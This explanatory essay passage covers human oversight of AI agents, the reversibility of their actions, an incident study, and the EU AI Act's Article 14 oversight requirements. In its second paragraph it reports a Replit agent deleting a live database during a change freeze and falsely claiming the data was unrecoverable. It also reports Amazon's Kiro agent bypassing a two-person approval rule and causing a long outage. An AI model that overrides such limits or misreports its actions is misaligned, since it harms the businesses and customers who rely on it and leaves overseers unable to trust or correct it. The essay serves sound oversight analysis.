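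Supervising software is much easier than supervising a car in one respect, because many of an agent's actions can be undone. Programmers keep earlier versions of their code, so a bad change noticed days later may set them back only a few days. A supervisor has until the harm becomes permanent to catch an error, which means days for a programmer and seconds for a driver. However, Anthropic's 0.8% figure counts single actions, and Claude classified them. A series of reversible steps can still do lasting damage if other people rely on the result before anyone corrects it.

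Wang, Zhu and colleagues collected 695 reported incidents in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) and found that what people could see, stop or undo depended on how a company had set up the agent as well as on the model. In July 2025, an agent from the software company Replit deleted the database of a live business during a freeze on changes, and the owner of the business learned of it afterwards. According to Yan and colleagues, the agent also wrongly reported that the data could not be recovered. If the owner had believed this, the data could have been lost for good. In another case, Amazon's agent Kiro, which had inherited an engineer's access rights, bypassed a rule that two people must approve changes and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. Engineers could restore the service, but the outage had already affected customers who had never dealt with the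 agent.

The incidents come from public databases, which favour dramatic failures and leave out tasks that went well, so they can't be used to work out how often agents fail. Wang and colleagues found all 12 of their failure types both where people took part in every step and where the agent led. Requiring a person's approval at each step therefore doesn't eliminate any type, although it may make some rarer or easier to reverse.

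### What Article 14 asks of overseers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. An agent that only writes ordinary software would usually not be covered. According to Mitchell and colleagues' summary, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, interpret the system's output, and disregard, override or reverse it. They must also be able to interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

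The article requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias. Awareness is a modest safeguard, since Skitka's warnings didn't help students notice the events that their aid had missed. The article doesn't specify how many errors an overseer can miss before oversight is ineffective, or how much time an overseer should have per decision, so a company could provide every control on the list to someone who approves a case every ten seconds.

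For certain systems that identify people remotely, such as by face, the article generally requires two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. Working in pairs didn't help Skitka's students, but they shared a task and could rely on each other. Separate checks should do better if the second person doesn't know what the first decided.

EU lawmakers have postponed these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as hiring software, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.
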